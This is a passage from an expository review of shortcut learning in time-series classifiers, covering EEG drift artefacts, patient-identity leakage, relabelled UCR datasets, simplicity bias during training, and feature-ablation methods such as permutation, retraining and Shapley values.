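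Palazzo and colleagues blamed the difference on the length of Li's sessions, which ran for more than 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original study. Bored participants might stop attending to the images, leaving little in the signal except drift. They also objected that Li's group had analysed each person separately, which makes drift easier to exploit than combining data from several people does. But this objection does not defend the original result, because the single-time-step test used the original data with all six people combined.

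Filtering out a constant level doesn't fully remove the shortcut either. In Li's filtered recordings, a convolutional network still predicted the arbitrary block labels with 47.7 percent accuracy, against 60.5 percent for real object labels in the block design. The network was still identifying the blocks by something other than a constant level, much as short-term drift still identified the gases. Palazzo's group found a weaker effect of the same kind. With one choice of filter, their best network scored 40.5 percent on the block design and 15.8 percent on arbitrary labels, so by their own figures drift explained only part of the accuracy.

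The most direct test is to show the images in random order and keep the true labels. All of Palazzo's networks then scored at about chance. Palazzo and colleagues attributed this to rapid random presentation, which in their view suppresses the brain's response to each image.

Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues weakened this explanation in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. They showed one man 40,000 images in random order over ten sessions, with each image on screen for two seconds and followed by a one-second pause. The average response to an image appearing was clearly visible in every run, which suggests that he was watching. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0 percent accuracy, where chance was 2.5 percent. The network that Palazzo's group had used to reach about 50 percent scored 2.5 percent. Each run still lasted 20 minutes and there was only one participant, so the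 study does not fully rule out the objection about attention. But if half a second of EEG held enough information for 50 percent accuracy, a dataset 20 times the size of the original should have produced more than 7 percent.

The same design may still be creating shortcuts. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which people wrote letters one block at a time. The classifier tended to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, more than the letters' shapes would explain. If the blocks came in alphabetical order, the classifier may have been estimating when each letter was recorded.

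### Recognising the patient

A classifier can also learn to recognise the person a recording came from. In most diagnostic datasets each person has a single diagnosis, so a model that recognises the person can predict the label from identity alone. This works whenever windows from the same person appear in both the training and test data. Pebrianto's comparison of splits suggested that activity classifiers benefit from this, but the gap between the two scores could have had other causes.

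Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?*, tested the idea by reassigning people's diagnoses at random. All of a person's windows still shared one label, but the label was now unrelated to their health. They then trained Medformer, a transformer for medical recordings, with each person's windows divided between training and testing, so the model could beat chance only by identifying which person a window came from.

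| Dataset | People | F1 with true labels | F1 with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADFTD (EEG, dementia) | 88 | 97.56 | 97.12 |
| PTB (heart recordings) | 198 | 99.90 | 99.69 |
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 17,596 | 88.02 | 71.15 |

On the two smaller datasets, meaningless diagnoses were almost as easy to predict as real ones. The drop on PTB-XL makes sense because it has far more people to tell apart and only about 11 windows per person, compared with about 790 in ADFTD.

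This proves that recognising people is enough to produce such scores, but not that the model did so when the labels were real, since it could then also use signs of disease. Tests on new people with the true labels give stronger evidence. F1 fell to 50.65 on ADFTD and to 59.97 on PTB-XL, which is lower than the score for random labels on familiar people. Most of what the model had learned about dementia patients in ADFTD did not carry over to other patients.

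The experiment does not show what made each person recognisable. It could be the shape of the heartbeat or a typical voltage level, which might depend on the skin or the fit of the electrodes. Either would be a shortcut in a diagnostic tool for new patients, but a legitimate cue in a device that has to recognise its owner, provided it stayed the same from day to day.

### Relabelled tasks in the UCR archive

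In some benchmarks, identity is the correct answer. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 datasets in the UCR archive to their sources. They judged that 52 have constructed targets, meaning labels that don't correspond to a real prediction problem. Some of these datasets come from simulations or staged recordings. Others come from genuine studies, but the archive uses the data for a different question.

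| Dataset | Purpose of the source | Question in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| PigAirwayPressure | Detect bleeding | Which of 52 pigs is this? |
| CinCECGTorso | Find the location and extent of heart damage | Which of four people is this? |
| AllGestureWiimote | Identify the user | Which gesture is this? |

PigArtPressure comes from the same bleeding study, and its 52 classes are also individual pigs. This helps explain why quantiles, which ignore the order of the values, beat every feature library on it. Each pig may have its own typical distribution of blood pressure, which is a valid cue for telling pigs apart but could be a shortcut in a bleeding detector if the training data contained more bleeding from some pigs than from others.

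Whether drift counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. ECGFiveDays contains heartbeats from one person, labeled by which of two dates they were recorded on. A shift in the equipment's resting level between those dates would be a fault in a study of heart disease, but here it would be valid evidence of the date. A high score on the dataset is therefore poor evidence that a method can find anything medically useful in a heartbeat.

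The figure of 52 depends on a judgement about which datasets to count. Swelam and colleagues include the AllGestureWiimote datasets because the study that produced them was about identifying users, but recognising gestures from a handheld controller might also be useful. They accept that the archive is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but object to treating the average score as a measure of how well a method would work in practice.

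They also found 41 datasets whose test sets are not independent of the training sets. In 17 of them, at least one test series is an exact copy of a training series. PowerCons is the worst of the examples they give, with 67 copies among 180 test series. In the other 24, the split does not suit the task. In SemgHandSubjectCh2, for instance, the task is to identify which of five people produced a muscle recording, but each person was recorded in only one session. A classifier could learn how the electrodes were placed in that session, which would be useless once someone removed and reattached them.

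The true number may be higher than 41, because 65 datasets lack the person or session information needed to check. Without such records, nobody can establish where a cue came from. Dennler and colleagues could trace the drift in the gas data only because Vergara's team had published the raw recordings with timestamps in the file names.

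## Why training favours level-like features

A network that could use either level or order often learns level first, partly because of how training works. Training uses gradient descent, which changes the network's weights in many small steps. Each step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error. In the worked example, the first step can be calculated by hand.

### The first training step

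Take a linear unit, which multiplies each value in the window by a weight and adds up the results:

s = c + Σ wₜxₜ

A positive score s means class B and a negative score means class A. Let y be +1 for windows of class B and −1 for windows of class A. The logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−ys)). Averaged over all possible windows, one step of gradient descent changes each weight by

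Δwₜ = η E[y xₜ q], with q = 1/(1 + e^(ys))

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, E is the average over windows, and q is the probability that the unit still gives to the wrong class. If all the weights start at zero, every score is zero and every q is ½. Because the classes are equally common, the formula becomes

Δwₜ = (η/4) × (mean of xₜ in class B − mean of xₜ in class A)

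The difference between the class means is 1 at every time step, so all 100 weights rise by η/4. The new score is 25η times the window mean, so the unit now responds only to level. Its threshold is still wrong because c has not moved and half the windows of class A have a mean above zero. Later steps correct this by lowering c.

Smoothness has no effect on this step, because the formula contains only the average value at each time step and autocorrelation leaves those averages alone. If class B had no offset, every weight would stay at zero. Further training would not help either, because the logistic loss of a linear unit has no lower point to find once the gradient is zero. (Real networks start from small random weights, but their first scores are also close to zero, so much the same reasoning applies.)

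The formula favours any difference in the class means, not only a difference in level. If the class means differed only at step 37, only w₃₇ would change, and the unit would learn a value tied to that step. This probably matters for the UCR archive because, as Swelam and colleagues point out, every series in many of its datasets was aligned to a common reference before release, which turns time steps into features.

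Measuring smoothness requires products of neighbouring values, xₜxₜ₊₁, or something that behaves like them. A neural network has to build these products in its hidden layers before it can use them, and even ready-made products would not help it measure smoothness at first. Their average is 0.5 in class A, where neighbours are correlated, and 1 in class B, where both values average 1. The first training step would therefore raise their weights and use them as another measure of level, although the most accurate rule gives them negative weights (−2/3 each, if the noise is normal).

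### Why the other cue may never catch up

A network that learns level first may not go on to learn order, because the factor q shrinks as the network improves. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the network gives a window's correct class a probability of 99 percent. That window then pushes on every weight 50 times less than it did at the start, including the weights that could measure smoothness. In the worked example, most of the remaining push would come from the roughly one window in a thousand that is misclassified when only level is used.

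This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) analysed it in a simplified network with two features that overlap in the same examples, and proved that strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues moved two curved clouds of points slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. A network with 500 hidden units then used only the points' horizontal position, although it had used their vertical position before the move.

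In their best-known experiment, a network had to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 or 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1 percent accuracy on the training images and 23.7 percent on the test images. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, raised test accuracy to 68.4 percent. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0 percent.

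This is weaker evidence of gradient starvation than it seems, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 percent of them. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the penalty using the test conditions, which a developer usually cannot do.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided the first problem in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by making the cues equally informative. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number separated the classes at a single threshold. Each of the others also determined the class, but through five alternating bands, so using it required four thresholds. When Shah and colleagues replaced the simple number with random draws, the trained networks' accuracy fell to chance. Replacing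 all the other numbers instead had no effect.

The networks relied on the simple number even when it was the worse cue. In another version of the experiment, it could predict only 95 percent of the labels, while the other numbers, now with seven bands, could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple number and reached about 95 percent accuracy. When it was removed, the same kinds of network reached 100 percent.

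Level is the simpler cue in a similar sense, since a flat boundary separates the classes by their means, while separating them by smoothness takes a curved one. This is an analogy, though. One of the networks Shah and colleagues tested was recurrent, but their lists had no time order for it to use.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

Researchers have also studied which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) started with a single unit and solved that case. They used squared error instead of logistic loss, but the weights again first pointed along the difference between the class means. The weights then adjusted to the covariances, which measure how much each input varies and how strongly pairs of inputs vary together, and only later reflected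 more complex statistics.

To test this on deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues made artificial copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest copy kept only the mean and covariances of each class, so its images looked like coloured noise. A network trained on it did as well on real photographs as one trained on the real set, but only for about the first 50 training steps. With two more realistic copies, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Early in training, the network apparently used little beyond means and covariances.

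In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited images of one class to have the mean and covariances of another. Early in training, the networks relied on these simple statistics. After 1,024 steps, one family of networks assigned over 40 percent of the edited images to the new class, where chance was 10 percent. By the end of training, that share had often fallen below chance.

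For time series, these results support "level before order" only for the mean, which classifiers learn first. They give no reason to expect classifiers to learn the standard deviation before the correlation between neighbouring values (smoothness), because both are covariance statistics.

More recent work extends the finding to other kinds of model. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers trained on text learn interactions among a few words before interactions among many. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks that remove noise from images. These networks relied on relations between pairs of pixels for about 1,000 training steps before more complex relations helped.

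### Tests on sequences

Text is a closer comparison for level and order, because word frequencies do not depend on word order. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models saved throughout training. They generated some sequences that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words), and others that also matched the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. Early in training, the models' error reached a low point on the first kind of sequence before it did on the second.

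*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) made the comparison under tighter control. It used sequences of two or three symbols in which each symbol depended only on the one before. Every sequence had its own random transition probabilities, so a two-layer transformer had to estimate them from the symbols it had already received. Early in training, the transformer guessed uniformly. It then predicted each symbol from how often that symbol had appeared so far in the sequence, ignoring order, and stayed close to this rule for a long time. Finally, its error dropped suddenly as it began to use the preceding symbol.

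The simple rule, which uses only symbol counts, seems to have delayed the transformer in learning the better rule, which uses order. When Edelman and colleagues trained it on sequences whose symbol counts carried no information, it learned to use order much faster, even when measured on the original kind of sequence.

Both experiments involve predicting the next symbol, whereas the LSTM study by Sunil and Balasingam is closer to classifying a window of measurements. Their series were random walks recorded with measurement noise. In one experiment, the classes differed in how far the walk moved at each step, which also changes the spread of the values. The LSTM improved steadily as this difference grew. In the other, only the measurement noise differed, and the LSTM stayed near chance over much of the range.

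The second difference is mostly in the order of the values. If the noise variance in one class is 100 times that in the other, the variance of the step-to-step changes roughly triples, but the variance of the values around the window mean rises by only about 5 percent. A method that fitted the correct model to each class eventually reached high accuracy. The LSTM's result is consistent with a preference for level-like features, but the LSTM had only 16 hidden units and was trained on only 500 sequences, so it may have been too small.

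### Design choices that shift the balance

Many networks average their internal activity over time just before the output. This can discard information about order, depending on the processing that comes before it. Suppose a filter computes the difference between neighbouring values, xₜ₊₁ − xₜ. The average of these differences over the window is (x₁₀₀ − x₁)/99, which contains almost no information about smoothness. But if the network first sets negative differences to zero, as the common ReLU function does, the average is about 0.40 in class A and 0.56 in class B, whatever the offset. Averaging therefore favours level most strongly when little nonlinear processing comes before it.

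Rocket, the predecessor of MiniRocket, keeps the maximum of each filter's outputs and the share above zero instead of the average. O'Rourke and colleagues explain that the maximum shows whether a pattern occurs anywhere in the window, and the share above zero shows how common it is.

Normalising each window separately makes the class means zero at every time step, so the linear unit learns nothing from its first step. Normalising the whole dataset instead subtracts the shared mean of 0.5, which puts the threshold in the right place from the start, so a single average step produces the level classifier. It also helps somewhat with the order cue, because the average product of neighbouring values becomes larger in class A than in class B. If those products were supplied as inputs, their weights would move in the right direction from the first step.

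A transformer without position codes can use only level-like features if every time step can attend to every other and the model averages over time at the end. Adding position codes makes order available, but the model may be slow to learn to use it. In a simplified transformer that Edelman and colleagues analysed, the first gradient step mostly favoured the current symbol, although the previous symbol was the one that mattered. The previous symbol gained the largest weight only at the second gradient step.

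The model's depth also matters. A one-layer transformer never found the order-based rule in their experiments, and *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) cites similar results for other shallow transformers. Recurrent networks may have an advantage in learning such rules because they process a sequence one step at a time. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that recurrent networks needed fewer training examples than transformers on tasks that require tracking a changing state.

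Some designs favour slow changes over fast ones, and therefore favour level, because the mean is the slowest component of a window. State space models, which carry a running summary forward by a linear rule, have this bias from their starting weights. *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* (Yu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary training does not remove the bias, but that designers can weaken or reverse it. In forecasting, *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer that grouped values into blocks of 16 captured fast oscillations much less well than one that took them singly.

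### When order comes first

Training does not always favour level, even in the worked example. If the offset were 0.3 instead of 1, the class means would differ by 0.3, while the average products of neighbouring values would differ by 0.41 (0.5 in class A and 0.09 in class B). In a model that already has these products as features, the first training step would then move the weight on order further than the weight on level, and in the right direction.

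The amount of data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a good rule keeps the combined length of the rule and the corrections to its errors short. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but it only has to be described once, while the bits it saves on corrections add up with every example. If it took 1,000 extra bits to describe and saved 0.01 bits per window, it would give a shorter total beyond 100,000 windows. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features roughly as this account predicts. However, more data does not always help, because the complex feature may be the unreliable one.

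Some networks learn to respond to change instead of level. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a network in which a single number m controls memory. An input k steps before the end reaches the output multiplied by mᵏ, so a positive m gives a weighted running total. In one task, the target's correlation with the inputs was multiplied by 0.6 for each step back in time. With uncorrelated inputs, m settled at 0.6. When neighbouring inputs correlated at 0.9, it settled at −0.5. Starting with the latest, the inputs then have weights in the ratio 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the output depends heavily on how the latest value differs from the one before.

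Neighbouring prices are also highly correlated, so this might seem to rule out a preference for level in market data. But the result depends on the target as well. Memory becomes positive when

(target's correlation with the previous input) / (its correlation with the latest input) > correlation between the two inputs

The label in the worked example is equally related to every time step, so the left side is 1 and memory grows. Fokam and colleagues confirmed the threshold on 19 real series, including financial ones. However, their networks were linear and predicted a number rather than a class.

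The preference for simple statistics may also come partly from the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how networks change during training, suggests that networks may just learn the most frequent patterns first. They would then learn simple statistics first only because those statistics are common in nature or in the data people collect. If so, a network trained on a dataset in which order was the more frequent cue could learn order before simple statistics.

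Results on images may not carry over to time series either. Refinetti and colleagues called for tests on other kinds of data, but later researchers have run them mainly on text. In 2025 Ibarra and colleagues still described shortcut learning in time series as largely unexplored. None of the experiments above tested whether a classifier of prices or sensor readings uses level before order as it trains. For such data, "level first" is still a prediction based on the mathematics of simple models and on experiments with images and text.

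## Feature ablation

A developer can use feature ablation to test directly whether a particular classifier uses level, order or both. This means removing or neutralising part of the input, or of the model's internal activity, and measuring the change in performance. The interpretation of that change depends on what replaced the missing feature and whether the developer retrained the classifier between measurements.

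### Three questions about one feature

Let f be a trained classifier and Acc(f, D) its accuracy on a set of test windows D. The cheapest kind of ablation leaves f alone and edits the test windows. If D′ is the same set with the feature replaced by an uninformative value, the effect is

Acc(f, D) − Acc(f, D′)

This estimates how much the trained classifier relies on the feature. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, describe the best-known version, permutation importance, which takes the replacement values from other test examples. (The permutation moves a feature's values between windows. It does not move time steps within a window.)

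Another option is to remove the feature from the training windows too, and train a new classifier f₋ on what remains:

Acc(f, D) − Acc(f₋, D₋)

Here D₋ is the test set without the feature. The difference is small if the other features can make up for the missing one, so it estimates whether the feature is needed. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced the method as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), where a covariate is an input.

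Finally, one can train a classifier f₊ on the feature alone and compare it with a rule f₀ that ignores its input and always gives the same label:

Acc(f₊, D₊) − Acc(f₀, D)

Comparing a model that keeps only one feature with a constant rule estimates whether that feature is sufficient. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same comparison for models that predict numbers, with the training average as the constant rule. Burk and colleagues think that keeping a single feature is rarely useful, because simpler measures of association serve the same purpose, but that keeping a group of features chosen from knowledge of the data is more useful. The mean and standard deviation of a window are such a group, and Henderson and colleagues ran a classifier with only these two features on the whole UCR archive.

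When every window is given the same mean, the accuracy of the level classifier from the worked example falls to 50 percent, so it relies on level completely. But a new classifier trained without level could still reach 99.5 percent by learning the order rule, so level is hardly needed for the task. Both results are correct, but the second describes the data and the training method rather than the original classifier. Someone who ran only the retraining test might wrongly conclude that level was unimportant to the original classifier.

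*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) considers the ideal case, in which classifiers trained with and without a feature both output the true probabilities. It proves that if their losses differ, the feature carries information about the label that the other features lack. With cross-entropy (the logistic loss, extended to any number of classes), equal losses also mean that the feature adds no information. Accuracy is a coarser measure, because a feature can change the probabilities without changing which label is most likely.

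Accuracy measurements on real classifiers are also noisy. In the worked example, adding level to order raises accuracy from 99.5 to over 99.9 percent, so level carries some extra information. But the gain is only about five windows in a test set of 1,000, and a neural network retrained from a different random start could easily gain or lose that many. Burk and colleagues therefore advise repeating the replacement or the training several times.

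### Ways of removing level

Removing level requires an operation on the whole window, because level is not a separate column that can be deleted. Most such operations also remove something else.

| Operation | New value at step t | What it removes besides the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | xₜ − x̄ | Average gaps between channels |
| Z-normalisation | (xₜ − x̄) / s | Those gaps, and the spread of each channel |
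| Differencing | xₜ₊₁ − xₜ | Those gaps, and most of any slow change |
| High-pass filtering | xₜ − gₜ, where g is a smoothed copy of x | Those gaps, and nearly all slow change |

Subtracting the mean is the most precise of the four ablations. With one channel, it removes only the window's average and leaves its shape intact. With several channels, subtracting each channel's own mean can remove more than intended, because it also erases the average differences between channels. In a limit order book, for example, it erases the average gap between the best buying and selling prices, which indicates how easily a share can be traded.

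Differencing weakens slow movements and strengthens fast ones. It multiplies the height of a wave that repeats every P steps by 2 sin(π/P), which is 0.06 for a wave that fills a 100-step window and 2 for one that alternates at every step. Differencing also changes the order cue in the worked example. The autocorrelation r of the differenced values is about −0.25 in class A and −0.5 in class B. Both are below the order classifier's threshold of 0.25, so it labels practically every window B and scores 50 percent. This drop could wrongly suggest that the order classifier depended on level, which it never uses. The differenced windows still contain plenty of information about the class, because the differences have variance 1 in class A and 2 in class B, but a classifier would need retraining to use it.

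High-pass filtering is the usual way to remove gravity from accelerometer data. *UniMiB SHAR* (2016), a dataset of activities and falls recorded with smartphones, estimates gravity with a filter that keeps only frequencies below about 0.3 Hz, then subtracts the estimate from the signal. One cycle at 0.3 Hz takes 3.3 seconds and the dataset's windows last about three seconds, so the filter removes little within a window except its mean and slow drift. In a ten-second window, it would also remove movements that repeat up to three times, such as slowly turning the wrist back and forth.

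Level can also vary within a window. *Mantis* (2025) tested this on the UCR archive by adding features to catch22 instead of removing them. Adding the mean and standard deviation of the whole series raised average accuracy by 0.75 percent, while adding them for each of eight pieces of the series raised it by 3.58 percent. The larger gain isn't purely due to level, because eight means in sequence also show roughly how the series moves. The smaller gain probably understates what level could contribute, since most of the archive's older datasets were z-normalised before release.

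*QUANT* (2023) represents each series by quantiles and compares subtracting the mean from all, half, or none of them. Subtracting it from half gave the highest accuracy. This is probably because the absolute height of the values helps on some datasets and ignoring it helps on others, and with both kinds of features the classifier can use either.

### The replacement value

Subtracting the mean sets a window's level to 0, which a classifier may still use as evidence. The combined classifier outputs B whenever the mean is more than twice r, so if every window is given the same mean c, it outputs B whenever r is below c/2. The choice of c therefore sets the classifier's threshold on the order cue.

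| What happens to the window mean | Level | Order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Subtracted, so it becomes 0 | 50% | 99.5% | 77% |
| Set to 0.5 | 50% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Set to 1 | 50% | 99.5% | just under 70% |
| Swapped with a random window's | 50% | 99.5% | 73% |
| Swapped with that of a window with similar r | 99% | 99.5% | 99% |

If every window's mean is set to 0, the level score favors class A for all of them, as it did when class B lost its offset. Setting the mean to 0.5 makes the level score 0, so the order score alone determines the prediction. The loss therefore depends on which constant the experimenter chooses: the same classifier loses 23 percentage points with a mean of 0 and half a point with a mean of 0.5.

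A mean of 0.5 is the neutral replacement here because it favours neither class, even though it is rare in both. A mean of 0 is a more normal value for the data, but it is typical of class A and so would favour that class.

Many researchers use the average over the training set, which is 0.5 in this example because the classes are equally common. If nine windows in ten belonged to class A, the average would be 0.1. The combined classifier would then output B only when r was below 0.05 and would mislabel about 27 percent of class B.

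Swapping means between random windows avoids having to choose a constant, but half the windows receive a mean from the other class, which gives the classifier false evidence about level as well as hiding the true level. The test in the last row of the table avoids this by swapping means only between windows with similar r. Burk and colleagues call this conditional feature importance and recommend it for inputs that depend on each other, because ordinary permutation produces combinations that would not occur in real data. But r nearly always identifies the class, so the replacement mean nearly always comes from the same class, and the level classifier keeps 99 percent of its accuracy even though it uses only level. Like retraining, this test measures what level adds to the other cues.

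No formula gives a neural network's neutral value, but researchers can try several replacements. If all of them produce a similar drop, as they do for the level classifier when the replacement does not depend on r, the conclusion holds whichever one is used. If the drops differ, the range is more informative than a single figure for "the importance of level", which would be misleading.

### When one cue covers for another

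The combined classifier gives level and order equal weight in its sum, but it loses only half a point at a mean of 0.5 because order alone is enough for nearly every window. The small loss is therefore not evidence that the classifier barely uses level. To show that either cue can be enough, one has to neutralise them separately and together. One can neutralise level by setting the mean to 0.5. Smoothness is harder to edit in a window, but one can instead ablate the classifier's internal activity by fixing the order score at 0.

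| Level score | Order score | Accuracy of the combined classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | over 99.9% |
| Fixed at 0 | Intact | 99.5% |
| Intact | Fixed at 0 | 99.9% |
| Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 0 | 50% |

Removing one cue at a time accounts for less than one of the 50 points that the classifier gains over guessing. The two middle rows can also be read as keep-only tests, and in that reading each cue is sufficient. (Scrambling the time steps is another way to ablate order, with a replacement value of its own.)

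The posture experiment by Li and colleagues gave a similar result. Their model passed the mean of each accelerometer channel to both a small network that decided how to treat a window and a classifier specialised in standing, sitting and lying. Withholding the means from the classifier alone lowered macro-F1 from 96.4 to 96.2, while withholding them from both caused the eight-point drop described earlier. The means would have seemed almost useless from the first result alone.

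Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide credit between overlapping cues. The calculation starts with every cue masked, restores the cues one at a time, and averages each cue's improvement over all possible restoration sequences. In the combined classifier, level adds 49.9 points if restored first and about 0.5 if restored second, so its Shapley value is 25.2 points. The value for order is 24.8, which brings the total to the full 50. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to forecasting models, treating every value at every time step as a separate cue and masking it with the training average. It found that one-at-a-time scores gave too little credit to inputs that could substitute for each other. Ranking the inputs by Shapley value better identified those whose removal increased the error most.

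Equal Shapley values are ambiguous, though, because two cues that were useless separately and perfect together would also receive 25 points each. The table of all four combinations distinguishes these cases and is easy to compute, but each additional cue doubles its length.

*Photometric Redshift Predictions with a Neural Network for DESI Quasars* (2025) reports a related problem in a network that estimates the distance of quasars from their brightness in different bands of light. Two ultraviolet bands ranked near the bottom on permutation importance, yet estimates got worse when the network was retrained without them. According to the paper, permutation can undervalue an input if correlated inputs compensate for it, or if it matters only for some objects. Correlation can't be the whole reason, because inputs that fully compensated for the missing bands would also have kept the retrained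 network's estimates from getting worse.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

The main objection to editing test windows is that the edited windows may be unlike anything in the training data. Subtracting the mean gives class B windows a mean of 0 and an autocorrelation near 0, a combination found in neither class. A neural network's output for such a window may be more or less arbitrary, so accuracy could drop because the input is unusual rather than because information was removed.

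Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was evidently still there, and the original network had failed because it had not been trained on such images. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned in training to treat it as uninformative. Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore applies the same alteration to the training and test data and retrains the model from scratch.

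*REFIT* (2026) added a constant offset to wearable-sensor channels from new wearers, which changed the level of the signal without removing any information. The accuracy of the trained classifiers fell from 84.3 to 33.7 percent. These networks normalise their internal activity with averages and spreads stored during training. Recalculating those values from the new wearer's own unlabelled recordings brought accuracy back to 86.0 percent. The initial drop therefore shows that the classifiers needed the level to stay where it had been in training, though a developer who saw only that drop might have concluded that information in the level accounted for 50 points of accuracy.

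Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs but produces a different model from the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is reasonable, but if accuracy doesn't fall, the original model may have ignored the inputs, or it may have relied on them even though others could have replaced them. The level classifier is an extreme example of the second possibility.

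It is easy to confuse whether a fitted model uses an input with whether the input is needed, as a small experiment in the same paper shows. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 inputs, of which four contained the signal, while a shared disturbance affected all 16. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 inputs without signal first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it fell only once they had removed all 12 and started removing the informative inputs. They treat the early fall as a false alarm. But a linear model can use the 12 inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so the fitted model almost certainly did depend on them, as the test without retraining indicated. Retraining correctly showed that the 12 inputs were unnecessary, because the other four are enough to cancel the disturbance.

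Retraining can introduce a new cue. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves inform the retrained model. The same could happen in a time series if someone blanked the highest values in each window, because the blanks would mark where the peaks had been. Subtracting the mean from every window leaves no such marks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) advises caution in using remove-and-retrain to rank explanation methods, because it finds a bias related to how blurry the explanations are.

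Retraining also takes more compute, since each feature or group of features needs its own training runs. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every version of the data.

### Activity recognition without gravity

In *Bio-Inspired Self-Supervised Learning for Wrist-worn Accelerometer Data*, Tarale, Chu and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test the role of signal level in six collections of wrist recordings. They split each ten-second window into two parts with a 0.5 Hz filter. The fast part, mostly movement, went through a transformer pretrained on about 28,000 hours of recordings. The slow part, mainly gravity, skipped the transformer. A linear classifier received both parts and was tested only on people who were not in its training data.

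To ablate gravity, Tarale and colleagues withheld the slow part and retrained the linear classifier. The scores are macro-F1.

| Dataset | People | Activities | With slow part | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAD | 8 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| UMH | 25 | 29 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| PAMAP | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| WHARF | 17 | 14 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| WISDM | 51 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

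The average falls from 0.65 to 0.56. The linear classifier was retrained, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the drop. The slow part contains information that the movement features do not replace, and it matters far more in HAD than in WISDM, the dataset with the most people.

Level may not explain the whole drop. The classifier receives the slow part as 900 numbers, 300 per axis, in their original order, so this input includes slow turns of the wrist and changes of posture as well as the average angle of the watch. A narrower test would replace the 900 numbers with the three channel means. If the score stayed at 0.65, level would be enough to explain the gain. The transformer was also pretrained only on the fast part, so it had no opportunity to learn a substitute for gravity.

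Including gravity in the input does not guarantee a good score. Another pretrained network in the study received the raw signal, which includes gravity, and averaged 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 of the version without the slow part.

Tarale and colleagues also ablated part of the order information by switching off the transformer's codes for when each piece of movement occurred, again retraining only the linear classifier. Macro-F1 fell by about 3 points on average over five of the datasets, and by 8.2 on HAD. This is less than the loss from removing gravity, but much of the temporal structure remained because each piece of movement kept its internal shape and duration. On the other hand, the transformer had been trained with the codes, so part of the 3-point drop may reflect its unfamiliarity with inputs that lack them.

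### Level and volatility in financial data

In financial data, removing level can improve predictions. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Stock Price Data via Return-Volatility Normalization*, predict the next day's return on a share, which is a number and not a class. Their method, ReVol, turns each day's closing price into

(log return − average log return) / volatility

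with the average and the volatility estimated from the same window. This removes the price scale, the trend and the size of the fluctuations. A network predicts the next value of the normalised series, and the method then puts the removed quantities back to obtain a return.

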